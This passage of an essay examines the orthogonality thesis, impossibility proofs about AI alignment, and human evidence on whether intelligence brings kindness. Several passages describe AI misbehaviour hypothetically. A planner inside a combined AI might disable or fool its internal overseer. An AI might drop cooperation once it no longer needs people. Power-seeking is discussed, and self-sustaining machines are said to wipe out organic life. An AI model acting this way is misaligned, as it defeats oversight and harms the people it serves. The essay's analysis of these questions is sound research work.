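The proof applies Rice's theorem again, this time to the property of having a successor that matches the original in safety. It requires, among other conditions, that Φ turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one. A builder could avoid this by choosing a rule that accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that the new version is safe, much as tiling agents try to do with their goals. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices, and they are, because the system would have to reject good changes that it couldn't prove safe.

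Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have its safety permanently certified, but this doesn't follow from the theorem. A system that alternates forever between two programs already proved safe never stops changing, yet is easy to certify. Real AIs would change in more complicated ways, and certifying them might be very hard. But he himself says that his result doesn't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

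### Unpredictable systems and misaligned ones

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) claim in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. They argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that such systems will behave in ways nobody can fully predict or control.

But unpredictable behaviour need not be misaligned. A program could choose its chess moves by a calculation too long for anyone to anticipate, and resign if the chosen move is illegal. Nobody could predict its next move, but it would be easy to prove that it will never make an illegal one. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also ran experiments in which language models debated ten ethical topics while contrarian participants tried to change their positions. The experiments measured how easily the positions of particular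 models shift, which is no evidence about what every possible AI must do.

*Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) relies on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will ever finish. A machine therefore cannot always know in advance whether it will solve a problem or search for ever. That is true, but it is hard to see why a moral agent would need to know this. A doctor with a difficult case doesn't know whether more thought would settle it, so she thinks for as long as she has time and then acts, and a machine could do the same.

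*The Alignment Trap* (2025) describes its argument as a proof of logical impossibility, but the barriers it lists include "Can't Find It", "Can't Check It" and "Training Makes It Worse". These would be practical obstacles to building a safe AI, and they don't make the idea of one contradictory. One of its theorems is that safe policies have measure zero, which means roughly that a policy picked at random has zero probability of being safe. Such a set can still have infinitely many members that are easy to find deliberately, as the whole numbers are among the real numbers.

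### Three villagers who cannot agree

Other proofs concern benevolence itself. If the idea of what is good for people is contradictory, benevolence cannot be among the goals the orthogonality thesis covers, and a benevolent superintelligence is logically impossible.

Suppose a machine has to choose one of three projects, A, B or C, for a village of three people. From best to worst, Ann ranks them A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cat ranks them C, A, B. Ann and Cat therefore prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cat prefer C to A. Whichever project the machine chooses, two of the three villagers prefer the same alternative. If "benevolent" means never choosing something when a majority prefers an alternative, no machine can be benevolent in this case.

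The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majority voting, and that no method of combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, thinks Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI, partly because it assumes that nobody can compare the preferences of different people. Suppose the machine can measure how much each villager would gain from each project:

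| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Cat | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |

The rankings are the same as before, but now the machine has a good reason to choose B. Ann and Cat still prefer A, but switching to it would gain them only three points in total, while Ben would lose ten.

### Populations of different sizes

Eckersley is more troubled by theorems about populations of different sizes, because these cause difficulties even for a machine that knows exactly how well off everyone is. He reports several by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, including one that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unattractive conclusions. The best known is the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

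A simpler theorem of Arrhenius's uses four conditions that most people find plausible. The table applies them in turn, with made-up numbers for how good each life is:

| Population | Members | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1,000 people at 100 | |
| Q | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million more at 1 | At least as good as P, because the original people gain and the extra lives are worth living |
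| R | 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good as Q, because equality is worth the loss to a small minority |
| S | 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better than R, because everyone is better off |
| P again | 1,000 people at 100 | At least as good as S, because no number of barely worthwhile lives outweighs P's excellent ones |

Chaining the comparisons in the table implies that P is better than itself, which is impossible. Anyone who ranks all four populations has to reject at least one of the comparisons.

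If a benevolent machine must rank every population and satisfy all four conditions, it is logically impossible, and no amount of time or money could produce one. But no human could satisfy all four either, and people don't normally conclude from this that nobody has ever been kind. The theorem is a problem only for definitions of benevolence that require every condition at once, not for more modest definitions that allow hard cases to be handled imperfectly.

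### Dropping a condition or becoming less certain

One way out is to drop a condition, as the philosopher Michael Huemer does in defending the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI now, because there is so much uncertainty and political disagreement about which condition should go. This may well be right, but an objection to building the machine doesn't show that it is impossible. Eckersley adds that training an AI on human judgements would not avoid the choice, since people's own comparisons can be cyclic in the same way.

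He prefers to make the AI uncertain. It could decline to rank some pairs of populations, but he proves that it would have to decline at least two. If it accepts that Q is at least as good as P, R is at least as good as Q, and S is better than R, these rankings imply that S is better than P, so it cannot be undecided about that pair.

Alternatively, the AI could assign a probability to each comparison. Eckersley proves that if the circle has n steps, at least one of the conditions must have a probability of 1/n or more of being violated. For the four populations, this minimum is 25 per cent. In the village, the circle has three steps. If the AI gives each villager's ranking a one-in-three chance of being right, it will be two-thirds confident that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. Each majority then has a one-in-three chance of being wrong, which is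 the minimum for three steps.

An uncertain AI could ask people for guidance, or act only when one option is clearly better. Eckersley acknowledges that it would still sometimes violate a condition, so accepting this reply also means giving up the requirement that a benevolent agent always satisfy every condition. He thinks the AI would at least not systematically sacrifice the same values, and would behave more like wise and cautious people facing a dilemma.

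### Machines with different needs from ours

The philosopher Forrest Landry looks for the obstacle in the physical world. He argues that self-sustaining machines would in the end make the Earth uninhabitable for people, whatever goals they started with. Remmelt Ellen presents the argument, which they call substrate-needs convergence, in *The convergent dynamic we missed*. It runs roughly as follows:

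1. A self-sufficient AI consists of many parts that wear out, so it has to keep producing new ones, and these will vary.
2. It cannot foresee all the effects of these changes, because any model of the world is simpler than the world.
3. Some parts will happen to change their surroundings in ways that help similar parts to survive and multiply, and natural selection will favour them.
4. Preventing this would take more control than any system can have.
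5. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill organic life. Making silicon chips, for instance, involves deadly temperatures and chemicals.
6. So the machines will eventually wipe out organic life as a side effect. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

*Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of the theory, concludes that it is "impossible in principle" to build a self-sufficient machine ecosystem that is compatible with biological life. If so, a self-sufficient superintelligence that stays safe for people is physically impossible. The idea might still be free of contradiction, and a superintelligence could start out benevolent and might even remain so while failing to protect anyone. In *The Control Problem*, Ellen similarly distinguishes an AI that prefers not to kill people from one that does not in fact cause their deaths.

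Most of the dispute is about step 4. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a sympathetic summary, is meant only to show that the argument is plausible, not to prove this step. When a commenter asked for a link to the proof, a defender of the theory replied that people would first have to spend time understanding the premises. The summary's author said that the mathematics was beyond their understanding.

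No system can control everything, but it may not need to. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. One critic pointed out that engineers run very complicated systems with very low failure rates, and that a superintelligence could spend extra resources on backups. Defenders answered that backups work best when the underlying code isn't constantly changing, and one cited the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight despite procedures meant to prevent it.

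Another critic proposed a hundred layers of defence, so that if one failed, the other 99 would report it. Ellen's best answer is that error correction removes only the errors it can detect and leaves the rest to spread, as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria. A hundred layers with the same blind spot would be little better than one. This is a good reason to think the defence would be difficult, but the argument requires it to be impossible.

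Critics also noted that if the argument is correct, an aligned superintelligence would presumably work it out. It could then stop modifying itself, leave some essential tasks to humans, or shut down. The summary's author replied that someone else would build an AI without these restraints, which would make the safe one irrelevant. That may be true, but it concerns competition between builders and gives no reason to think that a restrained, benevolent superintelligence is physically impossible.

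The theory also has little to do with intelligence as such. One defender, when asked about bioengineered creatures that did the same work as advanced AI, said the theory would apply to them only to a limited extent, if at all. Without a proof of step 4, the theory mainly suggests one more way a machine's goals could drift, which builders would have to prevent.

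## Design arguments: could whoever builds an AI choose its goals?

Armstrong thinks a team that knew how to build a superintelligence could probably also give it the goal they wanted. His thought experiment about an ideal designer concerned agents that could exist, so he makes a separate claim about agents that people could build. If we could construct AIs of human level or above, he says, there would be "extremely little constraint" on their final goals, apart from his usual exceptions for unmanageably complex goals and goals about the agent's own intelligence.

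In a 2012 draft of the paper, Armstrong made a stronger claim, that if we could construct such AIs, we could construct them with more or less any final goal. AIs might instead turn up with all sorts of goals that nobody could predict, let alone choose, in which case the published claim would be true and the draft's claim false. Anyone who wants a benevolent superintelligence needs something closer to the draft's claim. Most of Armstrong's arguments are aimed at such a claim, because they describe ways to build an AI with a goal picked in advance.

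### Replacing the utility function

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome. In some designs, programmers write this function into the AI, and a separate planner looks for the actions with the highest expected number. They can change the AI's goal by replacing the function, without changing the planner. Armstrong says that the thesis is trivially true for AIs of this kind.

Rewriting a utility function changes an AI's goals only if the function drives the AI's behavior. An economist can describe a shopper's choices with a formula, but rewriting the formula won't change what the shopper buys. Armstrong points out that many possible designs, including neural networks and evolved programs, are not based on a utility function, and neither are humans. He therefore makes the rest of his case without assuming one.

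Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* that keeping a goal fully separate from an agent's skills can take a great deal of computation, which is a reason to expect few such designs in practice. A replaceable goal function also helps only a builder who can write a function for the goal they want, and nobody has written one for benevolence.

### Copying and editing people

Armstrong also argues that we could build a human-level AI with any goal that a human has ever had. This follows directly if the AI is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. For other kinds of AI he gives three reasons. Evolution has already produced minds with human goals, so a similar process could do so again. Human minds are our only model of general intelligence, so designers will probably imitate them. Human goals are also the ones designers understand best.

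People have had a very wide range of goals, and Armstrong suggests that AI builders could extend it further. They could reward a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, or run societies of AIs under different evolutionary pressures.

The argument is convincing for emulations, because a faithful copy of a kind person would be kind. It is much weaker for other AIs, because a process that produced something once may be useless for producing it again. Evolution also produced giraffes, for example, but nobody knows how to make bacteria evolve into giraffes again.

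Armstrong also suggests, more speculatively, editing a copied mind's goals directly. He imagines a charity worker obsessed with saving lives in poorer countries, who never meets the people she saves and doesn't want to. The builder replaces "saving lives" with "maximising the number of paperclips in the universe". This assumes that her concern for lives is stored in one place and that nothing else depends on it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so goals affect knowledge as well as choices. After the edit, the charity worker would know a lot about malaria but very little about steel. She could presumably learn about steel, so her lack of knowledge would be a handicap but wouldn't rule out the new goal.

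A builder who wants a benevolent AI could copy a kind person without changing the copy's goals. Copying is therefore Armstrong's best argument that an AI could have benevolent goals. But the argument covers only human-level AI, and a copied person might lose their kindness while becoming superintelligent.

### Threats, wages and committees

People's instrumental goals are more varied than their final ones. At gunpoint, a person will fill in forms, walk dogs or put sharks into tanks, and the threat doesn't make them less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building both the gunman and the victim into one AI. The victim is a capable planner that cares above all about its own survival. The gunman can be a quite simple part that measures progress towards the builder's goal and punishes or erases the planner if there isn't enough. A gentler version would resemble employment, with an internal reward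 in place of wages.

The combined system might pass Armstrong's informal test for having a goal, which depends only on outcomes. But the planner wants only to survive, and it works for the builder only as long as the simple part can catch it slacking. A superintelligent planner might find a way to disable the simple part. Armstrong proposes this arrangement for human-level AIs, where that is less likely. He adds that a human-like planner would quickly adopt the imposed goal as its own, like hostages with Stockholm syndrome, who come to side with their captors. But many hostages only want to escape, so the planner might not adopt the goal.

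The method also works only for goals that the simple part can measure. Paperclips are easy to count, but to enforce benevolence, the simple part would have to measure how well people's lives were going, and the planner would have a very strong motive to fool it. Even if the measurements were perfect, the planner would be helping people in order to avoid deletion, so it's doubtful whether the system would have people's good among its final goals.

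Builders could also combine AIs with different goals into one AI that pursues a negotiated mixture. Armstrong expects little or no loss of ability, since committees of two can work very well together. Suppose one AI cares only about people's safety and another only about their freedom, and they score three policies out of ten:

| Policy | Safety | Freedom | Average, equal weights | Average, 80% weight on safety |
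|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everyone indoors | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Leave everyone alone | 2 | 10 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Offer help that people can refuse | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

With equal weights, the combined AI offers help, which neither AI would have chosen by itself. So a combination can be better than either AI alone. But if safety gets 80 per cent of the weight, the combined AI locks everyone indoors. The builder still has to find suitable AIs to combine and know how much weight to give each.

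Armstrong's remaining devices are extras that he doesn't expect to work in every case. They include adding random errors to a program and having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence.

### Asking an Oracle

An Oracle is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. Armstrong would attach one to a human-level AI with the chosen goal, G. The human-level AI comes up with possible actions, asks the Oracle what each would lead to, and picks the one that best achieves G. Together they make a superintelligence with goal G. So anyone who thinks people could build human-level AIs with goal G, but never a superintelligence with that goal, must also think people could not build an Oracle.

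This is Armstrong's best argument about superintelligence, because the accuracy of a prediction doesn't seem to depend on what someone wants it for. A good weather forecast is as useful to an invading army as to a farmer. Armstrong adds that every superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. His opponents would have to say that an agent automatically loses this ability if its goal changes.

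The human-level AI may have trouble thinking of good actions to ask about. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10²⁰ plans, and checking them all at a million a second would take about three million years. It would do better to ask the Oracle which plan best achieves G. That is also a factual question, as long as the AI can say exactly what G is. It could ask which plan produces the most paperclips, but "Which plan is best for people?" is too vague. A benevolent human-level AI might also approve a harmful plan because it didn't understand the Oracle's description of the harm.

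Another difficulty is that an Oracle has to give honest answers rather than answers that serve some purpose of its own. To build one, people would need to control what a superintelligence aims at. Someone who doubts that they could make it aim at paperclips or benevolence may well doubt that they could make it aim at honest answers. The argument shows that a builder who can make an Oracle can probably make superintelligences with many other goals, but not that anyone can make an Oracle.

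### Incompleteness and Convergence

Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable when it concerns superintelligences that people build. The builders would have to use some process, such as directed evolution or an AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that process might be unable to reach every goal. He names two such claims, incompleteness and convergence. Incompleteness is the claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence is the claim that all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of goals that humans have now.

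Armstrong thinks much of Convergence's appeal comes from its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all highly efficient algorithms would accomplish the same task. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

His main argument is that designers would try to stop their AI's goals from converging, because their own goals are less likely to come about if the AI doesn't share them. A tyrant who suspected that very intelligent machines turn kind would use every trick to keep his own machine ruthless. If Convergence is true, attempts like this must fail for the vast majority of goals, even though the designer knows about the danger and a superintelligence with the desired goal could exist. An AI making itself more intelligent would have to fail in the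 same way.

He also asks why a project that misses its target should end up at one of a few goals. Accidents and faulty programming would seem more likely to produce AIs with a wider range of goals. This is a fair point against Convergence, but it doesn't show that builders could choose an AI's goal, because in these cases accidents would decide it.

Armstrong says that the argument from designers' resistance also works against Incompleteness, but less well, because it is more plausible that designers could not give an AI some types of goal. Dog breeders have produced both the chihuahua and the Great Dane, which would refute the claim that all breeding programmes end in spaniels. But no breeder has ever produced a dog with wings, and determination doesn't seem to be enough to produce one. Given the tyrant's determination, it is hard to believe that nearly every such project would fail, but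 much easier to believe that some would.

Suppose people can build a superintelligence, and let R be the set of final goals they could give it. With b for benevolence, as before, a benevolent superintelligence is practically possible only if b is in R:

| If this is true | R contains | Can people build a benevolent one? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's claim, read as a claim about choice | Nearly every goal | Yes, unless b is an exception |
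| Incompleteness | Possibly most goals, with large categories missing | Only if b isn't in a missing category |
| Convergence | A few goals | Only if b is one of the few |

Incompleteness can therefore rule out benevolence without Convergence. If the missing categories include goals that refer to the good of other beings, nobody could build a benevolent superintelligence, even if they could build ones whose goals concerned paperclips or grains of sand.

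Refuting Incompleteness wouldn't show that benevolence is in R either. Armstrong's published definition refers to large categories of goals, so Incompleteness would be false if benevolence were the only goal missing. (The draft's definition, "some goals", covers that case.) Showing that benevolence is in R takes an argument about benevolence specifically, and the existence of kind people is the only one of Armstrong's grounds that provides one.

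### What Armstrong says he has shown

Armstrong acknowledges these limits and claims only to have made the thesis more plausible for agents that people could build, not to have proved it. He thinks the thesis matters to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they need to work carefully to put good goals in. He expects a specific team to build the first AIs with specific methods. The team might give them exactly the goals it intended and only later realise they were the wrong ones.

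*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis similarly, taking it to mean roughly that training a very capable AI doesn't guarantee that the AI will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The paper concludes only that, if agents with most possible goals tend to seek power, we shouldn't be extremely confident before deploying an AI that it won't seek power.

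In a section of the 2012 draft that does not appear in the published paper, Armstrong expected the thesis to have "pretty much collapsed" by the time people were about to create the first AIs, because they would then know much more about which goals their methods produce. Until then, he proposed saying that, as far as we know, we could give a superintelligence almost any goal. A commenter objected that a Bayesian (someone who reasons by assigning probabilities) would ask how probable each goal is, not just whether it is possible. But Armstrong seems right that general arguments about what builders could do matter less once there are methods to test.

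### When only one route works

Builders might be unable to choose an AI's goals for practical reasons. In the comments under Armstrong's post on control, Wei Dai asks readers to suppose that the only practical way to build a superintelligence severely restricts its goals. His examples are evolutionary methods, and uploading the smartest humans and letting them modify themselves. He also supposes that attempts to build Oracles and general planning tools produce nothing that can compete with humans until someone already has a superintelligence.

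Dai's argument avoids the claim that Armstrong finds so hard to believe, that only agents with certain goals can plan well. Dai can accept that an excellent planner could exist for every goal. In his scenario, people reach the restricted kind of superintelligence first, and by the time anyone can build the other kinds, that first superintelligence may be deciding what to build.

Dai presents this as a supposition without evidence, and part of it now looks wrong. Since he wrote in 2012, companies have sold general-purpose AIs that answer questions and draft plans in many fields, without first having a superintelligence. Armstrong's copying argument also still works with uploading, because builders could upload a kind person instead of the cleverest one they could find, though a race between projects might push them towards the cleverest. But the method that leads to superintelligence could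 still restrict the goals builders can choose, which is Dai's central worry. Armstrong's list of devices is of little use to a builder whose method doesn't allow them.

A commenter on the 2012 draft described a way this could happen during self-improvement. An AI might need "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that are hard to formalise, to improve beyond a certain level. The same ability might reliably lead every agent to decide that one particular goal is the right one to have. Armstrong replied that one could say the same about mathematical ability. He also thought that philosophers had made progress only on how to decide well given a goal, not on how to have better goals. But he granted that the suggestion was an argument and that it provided a little evidence.

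Another commenter proposed that AIs with nearly any goal could exist but would be unstable, so that the slightest drift would carry them towards the right goal. People could then create a harmful superintelligence only by deliberately holding its goal in place, not through bugs or ignorance. The commenter gave no reason to expect drift in that direction.

### Did Armstrong pick an easy opponent?

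The critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that polled people about the meaning of the thesis argues that Armstrong refutes only an extreme opponent. He acknowledges that someone could contradict the thesis with a weaker claim than Convergence, but according to the essay, he spends the rest of the paper attacking Convergence. A more moderate opponent could agree that superintelligences need not all have similar goals and still expect most of them to, as most humans do. The essay also argues that "extremely little constraint" sounds like a claim that intelligence makes no goal much more likely than any other, when Armstrong has argued only that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible.

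Dai asked a similar question, wondering whether any AI researcher believes that diverse goals would be impossible even with unlimited computing power.

Some people hold the extreme view, or something close to it. Armstrong cites Kornai, who sees a worthwhile starting point in the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that all agents must respect one another's rights to freedom and well-being. He also cites Waser, who thinks any AI that starts with some mild constraints is drawn to certain moralities. According to the draft's opening note, the paper is aimed mainly at philosophers, and at the instinctive thought that a smart enough AI would work out the right morality. When a commenter warned that AI researchers would answer that their approach would probably lead to a benevolent AI, Armstrong called the paper a "first step" and offered to add a disclaimer.

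The charge is also slightly unfair to the Oracle argument, which applies to one goal at a time and so counts against Incompleteness as well as Convergence. But the essay is right that none of Armstrong's devices shows how often builders would end up with an AI that has each goal.

The essay's example of a moderate view is that nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, and that most of them will build one if it is not vastly harder to build than any other AI. Armstrong could accept this, since he expects designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. But the view assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they want, or something close to it, so an optimist who holds it needs a version of Armstrong's claim at least as much as a pessimist does.

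### Arbital's versions for builders

The Arbital entry has names for claims of this practical kind. Value loadability requires a feasible method that leaves the choice of goal free. Implementation dependence is the claim that the methods open to humans are varied enough to produce both AIs that are aligned with human values and AIs that are not. Pragmatic inevitability is the opposing claim that, for some particular goal, almost all humanly feasible methods lead to an agent that behaves as if it pursued that goal, perhaps among others.

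Suppose there are 100 feasible methods for building an AI. Ten of them always produce an aligned AI, and the other 90 always produce one that cares only about its own survival. Implementation dependence is true here but value loadability is false, since no single method lets builders choose the goal. Builders could still get an aligned AI by choosing one of the ten methods, if they know which ones produce it.

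If only one of the 100 methods produces an aligned AI, implementation dependence is still true, but pragmatic inevitability is arguably true as well, because 99 out of 100 is "almost all". The two are compatible in this case, although the entry says that implementation dependence negates scenarios that rely on inevitability. An aligned AI would be practically possible, but builders who didn't know which method to use would very probably get an unaligned one.

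Even if value loadability is true, builders still need to describe the right goal. The entry acknowledges this, saying that we could put a value-aligned framework into a value-loadable design if we could describe both.

The entry calls implementation dependence the core of the policy argument that solving the alignment problem is both necessary and possible, but it hardly argues for implementation dependence. The definitions are near the end, in a block marked as a comment. The entry points to formulas for agents that accept any goal, but those agents would need far more computing power than anyone has. Its section on pragmatic issues is a three-sentence to-do note that gives three reasons to doubt that builders could choose freely: some goals might be much harder to build and test than others, the first general AI might need a goal made of elements simple enough for it to learn, and people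 might be able to build only AIs whose goals concern the AIs' own sensory data.

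## Human minds: intelligence and goals in the one observed population

The example of kind people is the only part of Armstrong's case about builders that concerns benevolence specifically. Unlike paperclip maximisers, kind people exist, so they are physically possible. If one brilliant person has had a goal, the laws of nature allow that goal to coexist with that much intelligence. How much this helps depends on how far we can generalise from people, the only general intelligences whose goals anyone has observed for long.

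### Armstrong's scientists

Armstrong starts with scientists and mathematicians because they are the stereotype of high intelligence. He describes Darwin as very humanitarian, Newton as vindictive, Edison as belligerent in business and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun as amoral. His examples of evil include Ted Kaczynski, a mathematician who mailed bombs to strangers, and Shirō Ishii, an army doctor who ran Japan's germ-warfare experiments on prisoners.

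Armstrong takes these cases as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics. They are good evidence that brilliant people can be cruel, but because he chose the names, they are poor evidence that intelligence makes no difference. Finding four tall jockeys would show that a tall person can be a jockey, not that height is irrelevant to becoming one. Armstrong admits that many scientists had the conventional views of their time, and that few were in a position to show real evil.

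Some of the villains are also doubtful examples of bad final goals. Kaczynski thought technology was destroying human freedom, so he may have believed he was helping people. If so, he shows that a clever man can be disastrously wrong about means rather than ends. Serial killers who enjoy killing are better examples, and so are the crowds who used to enjoy public executions. Armstrong mentions both in his survey of human motivations, along with saints, firefighters, conceptual artists and people who eat parts of themselves. He adds that biographies of famous people understate the range of motivations, since their societies generally allowed them to rise.

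Even so, nobody seems to have wanted paperclips for their own sake. Like Bostrom, Cannon (2015) thinks humans represent only a small part of what is possible. But in *The Semi-Orthogonality Hypothesis* he also warns that a complex mind may be unable to have some goals that a simpler one can have. A human, for example, may be incapable of some of a butterfly's goals. So a goal that people have had might not be possible for every kind of superintelligence, though the thesis requires only that it be possible for some kind.

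### Intelligence and psychopathy

Psychopathy is a cluster of traits that includes callousness, deceitfulness, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse. Fictional psychopaths like Hannibal Lecter are often geniuses, and in 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley listed "good intelligence" as a feature of psychopathy. If intelligence made people good, psychopaths should be less intelligent than other people on average.

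Intelligence is only slightly linked to psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder and conduct problems. *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, antisocial personality disorder, & conduct problems* (Sánchez de Ribera, Kavish and colleagues, 2019) pooled 94 studies with a total of 46,784 people. It measured each link as a correlation, which runs from −1 (one trait always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relationship) to 1.

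| Trait | Correlation with overall IQ |
|---|---|
| Psychopathy as a whole | −0.07 |
| Its interpersonal side, such as charm and grandiosity | 0.14 |
| Its affective side, such as callousness and lack of empathy | −0.16 |
| Antisocial personality disorder (adults who persistently violate others' rights) | −0.13 |
| Conduct disorder (a similar pattern in children and adolescents) | −0.11 |

The affective side of psychopathy matters most for benevolence because it is the component closest to not caring about other people. Its correlation with IQ is small, but more than twice as strong as that for psychopathy as a whole, because the correlations for charm and callousness partly cancel out.

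Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues attribute the overall link mainly to impulsive and antisocial behaviour. Part of that link may have little to do with goals, because the standard checklist for psychopathy counts a lack of long-term planning as a symptom, and planning is one of the skills Bostrom means by "intelligence". Someone who plans badly will therefore tend to score higher for psychopathy, whatever their goals.

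The studies' results also vary, and about 83 per cent of the variation for overall psychopathy reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Nearly all the studies come from the United States, and the team did not register its methods in advance. An earlier meta-analysis, by O'Boyle and colleagues in 2013, found no association, but it left out prisoners, psychiatric patients and children.

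### How many exceptions a correlation leaves

If callousness and IQ both follow bell curves and have a correlation of −0.16, people with an IQ of 130, which is two standard deviations above average, should on average be 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 standard deviations below the mean for callousness. About 2.3 per cent of the population would be "very callous", defined here as at least two standard deviations above the mean.

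If intelligence and callousness were uncorrelated, about 22,750 out of every million people with an IQ of 130 would be very callous. With a correlation of −0.16, about 9,400 would be. That reduction is large enough to matter to anyone hiring from this group, but one person who is both very clever and very callous is enough to show that the combination is possible. Even a correlation of −0.5, far stronger than any in the table, would leave about 270 such people per million.

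If intelligence and callousness had a correlation of −0.9, virtually nobody would be both very clever and very callous. That still wouldn't prove that such a mind is impossible, because the correlation would describe only humans.

Even correlations this weak could matter a great deal for a superintelligence, because it would be far outside the human range. If the relationship stayed linear, a mind 60 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be nearly ten standard deviations less callous than the average person. But there is no good reason to assume that it holds that far. An IQ score compares a person with other people, so this mind's score of 1,000 would have no clear meaning. We therefore cannot infer from the human data whether a superintelligence would probably be kind.

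### Honesty and compassion

Studies of more ordinary traits have mixed results. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* (Fries, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) used a personality questionnaire to compare 617 members of Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test, with three reference samples totalling 112,637 people. The Mensa members scored 0.28 to 0.73 standard deviations higher on "honesty-humility", which includes treating others fairly even when one could get away with exploiting them. The average member therefore scored higher than 61 to 77 per cent of the reference group. The groups did not differ consistently in agreeableness.

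A disposition not to exploit people who can't stop you is what we would want in a superintelligence. But the members rated themselves, and they had volunteered for a survey that took about an hour. Clever people may also be better at seeing which answers make them look honest.

Stanek and Ones (2023), in *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability*, analysed data from millions of people. According to Nordot, they found that more able people tended to be more compassionate but less polite. By contrast, Colom and Shih Ma (2024), in *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology*, found a correlation of −0.24 between agreeableness and cognitive ability in a smaller sample of 299 Spanish students, 83 per cent of them women.

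### Cooperation in repeated games

Economists can observe behaviour instead of asking about it by having people play a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting gives a player more whatever the other does. When the same pair play repeatedly, however, each can punish the other for defecting.

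*Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of repeated prisoner's dilemmas played at different American colleges. Students' cooperation rate was 5 to 8 per cent higher for every 100 points on their college's average score in the SAT, a university entrance test. Because the meta-analysis compared colleges, which differ in much besides test scores, it doesn't show that the cleverest students at each college cooperated most.

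It also does not show that clever students care more about their partners. A selfish player may have a partner who cooperates until the first betrayal and then defects for ever. If there is always a 90 per cent chance of another round, the game lasts ten rounds on average. Cooperating throughout earns about 30, while defecting throughout earns 5 in the first round and about 9 afterwards, or 14 in total. A selfish player who can work this out will cooperate.

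If the chance of another round falls to 20 per cent, cooperating earns 3.75 and defecting 5.25, so the same player will defect. Armstrong argues that an AI skilled at cooperation would likewise stop cooperating once it no longer served the AI's purpose. A superintelligence that no longer needed people, and had no reason to fear them, would be in that position. The cooperation results are therefore evidence mainly about instrumental goals, and give little reason to expect such a machine to be kind.

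### People who are both able and kind

People who make large sacrifices to help strangers are better evidence of benevolent final goals. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied 65 people who had donated organs to strangers, 119 effective altruists (members of a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible) and 176 people from the general population. On average, the effective altruists said they gave away about 16 per cent of their income and the organ donors about 10 per cent, compared with under 4 per cent for the general population group.

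The two kinds of altruist had different strengths. Effective altruists did better than the general group on two sets of reasoning problems but worse at identifying emotions in written statements. Organ donors reported more empathic concern than either other group, and did better than the general group on one set of reasoning problems but worse on the other.

So strong concern for strangers can go with good reasoning, and more than one kind of mind seems to have such concern. But among effective altruists, those readier to change their minds in response to evidence reported giving and volunteering less. Law and colleagues suggest that such people may pay more attention to what else they could do with the money.

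People like these show that benevolence, at least in a rough form, is logically possible, and physically possible at human levels of intelligence. They don't show that it would persist at much higher levels, or in someone with much more power. Most kind people live among others who are about as clever as they are and can punish them for behaving badly, so it is hard to tell how much of their good behaviour is prudence. Giving a kidney to a stranger is hard to explain as prudence, but it doesn't show how the donor would act with power over the whole world.

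The example of the cruel scientists has the same limitation. It refutes the claim that human-level intelligence guarantees good goals, but a defender of the inevitability claim can answer that goodness arrives at some higher level. This answer is consistent, but it places the change above the intelligence of anyone on record, where nobody has been able to observe it. A defender who gives this answer also loses any support they might have drawn from clever people who are kind.

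Examples of harmful and benevolent people are not equally useful to a builder. A builder could make a harmful system by accident, without knowing how to produce a Kaczynski, but would need a method to make a benevolent one. Parents often raise kind children, but they start with a brain that evolution has already prepared for attachment and sympathy, and they still can't guarantee the result. Unless builders can copy a particular person's mind, they may have no equivalent starting point.

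### Did intelligence and values evolve together?

All these people, kind or cruel, also share an evolutionary history, so even billions of them are not independent tests of how intelligence and goals can combine. Francis Heylighen argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that this history makes intelligence and values inseparable in living things, because both evolved to keep organisms alive.

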